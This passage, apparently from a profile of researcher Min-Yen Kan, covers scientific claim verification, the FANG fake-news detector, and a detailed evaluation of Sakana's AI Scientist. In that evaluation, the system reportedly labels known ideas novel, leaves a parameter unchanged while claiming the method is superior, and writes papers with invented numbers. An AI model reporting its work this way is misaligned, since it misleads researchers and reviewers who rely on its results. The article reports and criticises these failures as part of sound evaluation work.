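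The scores are out of date, as several generations of stronger models have followed GPT-4. The test's narrow scope matters more today. It covers English-language computer science papers and mostly numerical claims, and each verdict is based on a single table, without the rest of the paper. *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification* (2025) introduced a newer test, SciAtomic, with tables from materials science, medicine and finance. But SciAtomic has only two labels, supported and refuted, so it leaves out the category that gave GPT-4 the most difficulty.

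### Detecting fake news from the way it spreads

Claims on social media often come without a table or any other evidence to check. Kan worked with Nguyen, Sugiyama and colleagues on *FANG* (2020), which aims to detect fake news from who shares an article and how people respond. The system builds a network of articles, news sources and users. Its links record which users follow each other, which sources link to each other, which source published each article, and what stance each user took towards it and when. Users can support an article in a neutral or negative tone, deny it, or repeat its headline.

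One false story in the data, about a Virginia politician and school bathrooms, attracted 38 posts in its first three hours, of which 78% repeated the headline and 3% denied the story. Denials rose to 10% over the next three hours. A true story about gun deaths drew nine posts at first, but more than half supported it. FANG learns such patterns with a graph neural network, which describes each article, source or user partly through its neighbours in the network. It can add new articles without retraining on the whole network.

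To recognise stances, the team trained a separate classifier on 2,527 labelled pairs of texts about 31 news events. Nguyen and colleagues reported that FANG detected fake news significantly better than earlier systems, even with little training data, and that what it learned also helped to predict how reliable a news source is. The method needs reactions to an article, so it is weakest in the first minutes after publication, when a warning would help most. Because it relies on those reactions, it could also classify a true story as false if readers disbelieve it.

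### What remains hard

Abhinav Ramesh Kashyap, Yajing Yang and Kan surveyed the wider field in *Scientific Document Processing* (2023), which they submitted in January 2022. They identify three features of scientific papers that neural networks handle poorly: their internal structure, their links to other papers, and everything in them that isn't text.

Software has trouble with the structure of papers partly because papers are long. LSTMs, the kind of network in Neural ParsCit, can handle only a few hundred words at once. Many LLMs can now take in a whole paper, which removes much of this obstacle. But software must also use the paper's organisation, because an equation in the methods section may be part of the central argument, while one in the evaluation section may only define a measure of success. A program that treats the paper as one long string of words can miss this difference.

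With citations, the information needed for a summary or a recommendation may be scattered over many papers, but most networks in the survey worked on one sentence or paragraph at a time. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues also point out that authors sometimes cite a paper for something it doesn't contain. When that happens, CL-SciSumm's Task 1A has no right answer, and a summary built from citances could repeat the error.

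A paper's main results are often in its tables, figures and diagrams, and the data and code behind the paper may be stored elsewhere. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues wanted systems that could combine all of these with the text. A fact-checker would then follow a claim from the sentence to the table, and from there to the data and code that produced the numbers.

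## Testing Sakana's AI Scientist, and Kan's public views on AI

In August 2024 the company Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, software that uses an LLM to carry out a research project from the first idea to a written paper. Sakana claimed that the system automated the whole research cycle, including peer review, for about $15 a paper. Most of Kan's earlier work was on software for reading papers rather than writing them.

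Joeran Beel, a professor of intelligent systems at the University of Siegen in Germany, spent a sabbatical at WING in October 2024. He and Kan installed and tried out the AI Scientist during the visit, according to WING's *Assessing the AI Scientist*. Moritz Baumgart, an undergraduate at Siegen, joined them remotely as a research assistant and did most of the hands-on work.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart reported their results in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), published in *SIGIR Forum*, a publication of the ACM's information retrieval group. They wanted to know how close Sakana had come to Artificial Research Intelligence (ARI), by which they meant AI that does research on its own and whose work cannot be distinguished from human research. They had first called it "Artificial General Research Intelligence", in a February 2025 version titled *An Evaluation of Sakana's AI Scientist for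 Autonomous Research*.

### What the researchers had to supply

Before the AI Scientist can start, a user has to describe the task, write working code for a baseline experiment in a special format, and provide some seed ideas. Beel and his co-authors chose the topic of green recommender systems, which aim to use less energy. They ran the AI Scientist on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024.

Their baseline program predicted how many stars people would give films, using MovieLens-100k, a standard set of 100,000 ratings by 943 users. It described each user and film with a short list of numbers, a method called matrix factorisation. To predict a rating, it multiplied each of the user's numbers by the film's matching number and added up the products. It learned by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly comparing predictions with real ratings and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce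 the error. The team measured the error as RMSE, the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and real ratings, so a lower score is better.

One seed idea was to vary the size of SGD's adjustments during training. The other was e-fold cross-validation, a variation on k-fold cross-validation, which is a common way of testing models. In the k-fold version, a researcher splits the data into k parts and trains the model k times, testing it on a different part each time. The e-fold version saves energy by stopping when more rounds would add little. Beel and two other colleagues proposed it in 2024, and Baumgart was lead author of a paper that year on using it to evaluate recommender systems, so the team was well placed to notice if the AI Scientist got the method wrong.

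### Ideas and experiments

The AI Scientist added ten ideas of its own. To check whether an idea was new, it sent queries to the search engine Semantic Scholar, looked at up to ten results per query, and could repeat this up to ten times. If it found no clear match, it labelled the idea novel.

The AI Scientist labelled all 12 ideas novel, including the two seeds, although several were well known. One was micro-batching, in which SGD processes a small group of examples at a time. The system also missed the existing papers on e-fold cross-validation, although they used that exact term and were on Semantic Scholar. Beel and colleagues blamed its reliance on keyword matching. In earlier trials, the system had occasionally judged an idea to be old, so the label wasn't automatic.

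For each experiment, the AI Scientist used Aider, an LLM coding assistant, to modify the baseline code in up to five rounds. Five of the 12 experiments (42%) failed because of coding errors, and the system often cycled through faulty versions of the same code. All five failures were among the ten ideas it had generated itself, while both of the researchers' ideas ran. With only 12 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the overall failure rate is about 15% to 72%.

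The abstract also gives a misleading figure for how much the system changed the code. It puts the average at 8% more characters per iteration, but the detailed results show growth of that size only in the first round. These are the averages for the seven experiments that ran:

| Round | Net characters added | Share of the original 6,260 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 529 | 8.5% |
| 2 | 118 | 1.9% |
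| 3 | 83 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 66 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 21 | 0.3% |

The average over all five rounds is 2.6%. This strengthens the authors' argument that the system adapted little, but net growth is a crude measure of adaptation. If Aider replaced a line with a better one of the same length, the count would not change.

Some of the code that ran gave worthless results. For e-fold cross-validation, the AI Scientist planned to try values of e from 2 to 5 but left e at 2 throughout. This fits the character counts, which show no net change to that experiment's code after the first round. The system also never reran the ordinary k-fold method for comparison, yet it presented e-fold as superior. Beel and his co-authors called this outcome impossible because e-fold can only save energy and at best match k-fold's performance.

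### The papers and the automatic reviewer

The AI Scientist wrote up all seven completed experiments in papers of six to eight pages. Four of the papers had structural faults such as missing figures, repeated passages or the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Four contained wrong or invented numbers. The median paper had five references, and only five of the 34 references across the seven papers dated from 2020 or later.

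In one paper, the system presented an algorithm as energy-efficient because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds and RMSE had improved. The paper didn't discuss the increase in memory use or whether the one-second saving could have been due to chance. None of the papers included confidence intervals or significance tests.

The system's own reviewing software recommended rejecting all seven. Its reviews criticized the use of a single small dataset, which was fair, though the researchers had supplied only one. It didn't catch the invented numbers or the missing sections. The software extracts the text from a PDF and can't interpret figures or tables, so it was poorly equipped to check results.

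The team also gave the reviewer ten papers written by people, five that human reviewers had accepted and five that they had rejected. They reported that it rejected nine, including four that the human reviewers had accepted, and that it accepted only one, which the human reviewers had rejected. These counts contradict each other, because if it accepted only a paper that the human reviewers had rejected, it must have rejected all five that they had accepted.

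Either the "four" should be five, and the software agreed with the human decisions on four of the ten papers, or people had also accepted the paper it accepted, and it agreed on six. A program that rejected every paper would have agreed on five. The software was clearly harsh under both readings, but ten papers are too few to show whether it could tell good papers from bad at all. Beel and his co-authors also pointed out that human reviewers often disagree, so their decisions are an uncertain standard.

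### Cost and time

OpenAI charged $42 for the main experiments, including the five failures. That is $6 for each of the seven papers. The researchers thought Sakana's figure of about $15 was realistic for more complex experiments.

Labor was the larger expense. The team spent about 5 hours installing the system, 15 writing the baseline code, and 10 thinking up seed ideas and checking and refining the output. Their estimate of roughly 3.5 hours per paper leaves out installation and divides the other 25 hours among seven papers. Including installation raises it to 4.3. More papers from the same baseline would have lowered the average, but a new topic would have needed new code.

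They estimated that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours to produce a similar paper and an experienced researcher 10 to 20, and concluded that the AI Scientist was 3 to 11 times faster. The human times are guesses, and the comparison treats the AI Scientist's papers as equivalent to finished student work, although more than half of its papers contained false numbers.

### How the authors read the results

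Beel and colleagues compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They thought reputable conferences and journals would probably reject them, but a student might pass a course with one if the instructor didn't look closely at the code. But they also called the system a significant leap, because almost no software could produce a complete paper a few years earlier. They regarded its faults as technical problems that later versions could fix, and expected such tools to become far more powerful.

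They also believed that many reviewers would struggle to distinguish the papers from human work. They defined ARI partly by whether reviewers can tell the difference, but they didn't test this, as everyone who read the papers knew that an AI had written them.

The February version cited a preprint by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which reported that 82% of scientists were less satisfied with their jobs after they began using AI. Three months later, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and had asked for the preprint to be withdrawn. The results of the AI Scientist test don't depend on the figure, but it should no longer be used as evidence of how AI affects scientists.

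### Limits of the study and later developments

The researchers acknowledged that they had used one dataset, one research area, one template and a fixed pair of seed ideas. A student at Siegen, Artur Papoyan, later repeated the test with the same dataset and the same version of GPT-4o. The results reported by Papoyan, in *AI Scientist in Practice*, were similar:

| | Beel and colleagues | Papoyan |
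|---|---|---|
| Experiments that failed | 5 of 12 | 3 of 8 |
| Ideas labelled novel | 12 of 12 | 4 of 5 |
| Papers examined | 7 | 5 |
| Median references per paper | 5 | 4 |
| Cost per paper | $6 | about $9 |

All five ideas in Papoyan's test were already known. The repeat makes it less likely that the first results were a fluke, but it used the same topic and dataset, so it can't show how the system performs on others. It also came from Beel's own university.

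Neither test measured how much the AI Scientist copied from earlier research. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the origins of 50 research documents written by LLMs. The experts judged that 24% either paraphrased existing work, with methods that matched step by step, or borrowed heavily from it. Another 32% partly overlapped with earlier work. The documents didn't credit their sources, and plagiarism detectors failed to catch the copying. Keyword searches like the AI Scientist's would also have trouble catching it, since an idea can reappear in different words.

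*Nature* covered the issue in August 2025 and interviewed Beel and Kan. According to a post by Beel on the website of his Intelligent Systems Group, Sakana's team replied in the article that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions of a kind common among human authors. That reply does not address the coding failures or invented numbers. Beel argued that reducing originality to an algorithmic search is simplistic, but he called the AI Scientist "a very promising step in the right direction".

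Sakana had meanwhile built a second version that did not need a template written by people. In 2025 it submitted three papers by the new version to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Reviewers accepted one, which the company withdrew before publication, as it had agreed with the organisers. Workshops have lower standards than the main conference, and one acceptance from three submissions is little evidence of reliability, but the result was better than anything the first version achieved in Beel and Kan's test. *Nature* published the Sakana team's paper on the AI Scientist in March 2026.

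By late 2026, AI systems were proving mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades and finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Beel, Kan and Baumgart had measured the failure rate of one early system running on a 2024 model. Their forecast of rapid improvement has held up better than their judgement that such tools had little practical value, which they had limited to the time of writing.

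### Proposals for handling AI-written research

Beel and his co-authors considered the tools too unreliable and recommended that publishers reject papers generated entirely by AI for now, and review this position regularly. They worried that researchers could flood conferences with papers made by slightly altering existing code. Reviewers were already overworked, and a paper with a convincing layout takes time to refute.

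For research involving AI, they wanted a complete log of prompts, code changes and abandoned runs. A reader of the e-fold paper, for example, could have seen from such a log that e had never changed. The AI Scientist's own records were incomplete because Aider often did not document its changes. The team therefore proposed a standard format, Research Process Markup Language, for automatically recording the code, data and settings.

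A second format, Research Attribution Markup Language, would mark the part AI played in each passage of a paper. "Generated" would mean that AI wrote the passage, "edited" that a person revised the AI's text, and "suggested" that a person wrote it from an AI's suggestion. The labels would also name the model and its version. They would help honest authors be precise, but an author who wanted to hide AI use could leave them out, and the paper acknowledges that software for detecting AI text is unreliable.

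The authors also called for benchmarks covering each stage of research and for a competition at a large conference such as SIGIR, where reviewers would judge papers written by AI and by people without knowing which were which. The competition would provide evidence on whether reviewers can tell the difference, which their own study lacked. They recommended that universities use oral examinations and in-class work, because students could submit AI-written papers as their own.

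Kan's group, WING, has continued in this direction. It lists students who joined to assess the growing range of LLM research agents. One of these students wrote a report on using LLMs to detect logical contradictions in peer reviews.

### Kan's own statements on AI

In a brief comment in the *Nature* article, Kan said that AI tools are here to stay and that "we need to find the right way of using them", as quoted in WING's *What counts as plagiarism?*.

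He was more specific in *Science*, which asked him about OpenScholar, an AI system that answers scientific questions by searching 45 million open-access papers. Kan warned that substituting such tools for the primary sources can be dangerous because nuances may be lost, according to NUS Computing's *Open-source AI program can answer science questions better than humans*. He thought the substitution might be more acceptable in fast-moving fields. He also praised the developers for releasing the system openly, which lets other researchers replicate the work, according to WING's *Open-source AI for science*.

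Kan had already spoken about openness on 12 November 2024, in a keynote at a Singapore conference on open research, the practice of sharing papers, data and methods freely. The talk was called *Pre-mortem* and subtitled "the Death of Open Research". A pre-mortem is an exercise in which people imagine that a project has failed and work out why. Kan applied it to an invented open research project to learn how to design better ones. He used the FAIR principles, under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (usable with other data and software) and reusable. According to a conference report from Nanyang Technological University, he also discussed what AI means for these principles.

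A year later he argued almost the opposite. At a September 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, he claimed that open scholarly databases hinder creative research. He made the same case the following month in an essay, *Research Fast and Slow, in the Age of AI*, with a disclaimer that he was taking the position for the sake of argument. The title adapts Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, analytical thinking, and Kan had used a version of it for a 2018 keynote.

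Kan described fast research as work that is easy to share and measure, and slow research as more deliberate and riskier. Open datasets, citation counts and search engines such as Google Scholar speed up fast research, and they most benefit scholars who already publish a lot. Kan argued that AI widens the gap by making fast research even faster, which pressures graduate students to post early versions of papers before someone else claims the idea. He asked whether a senior scholar could in good conscience tell a student to work on a problem with no ready dataset or leaderboard.

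Kan proposed that researchers spend some of the time AI saves them on slow research. He welcomed automation for most of the laborious work of making research FAIR, but not for findability. Choosing what to read and pursue "needs human touch", he wrote, because that first step shapes a researcher's taste and the direction of knowledge. He also urged researchers to tell the story behind their work in grant proposals, promotion cases and papers, so that metrics count for less. He compared this to university admissions, where officers consider stories and interviews as well as test scores. The argument is unusual for someone who ran the ACL Anthology for a decade and designed software to recommend papers, which may be why he presented it as a provocation.

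On 26 January 2026, Kan gave a keynote called "The Research Manifold" at a workshop on AI for scientific research, part of the Singapore conference of AAAI, an international AI society. He pictured research as a many-dimensional space in which each researcher is a moving point. Publications show where a researcher was at particular moments, so other people see only part of the path. He said AI agents are now entering and disrupting this space. In the abstract, quoted in WING's *Min's AAAI workshop keynotes (26–27 Jan 2026)*, Kan looks ahead to "centaur-like human–AI research teams". The next day he spoke at another workshop about five trends in information retrieval and argued that some researchers might do better not to follow them.

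In 2024 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide to AI governance, and Kan told the press that the region could benefit from suitable uses of AI. He was concerned that most of the data used to train existing models represents the region's people poorly. The models can therefore miss local languages, cultural norms and even everyday objects, according to NUS Computing's *ASEAN publishes guide on AI governance*.
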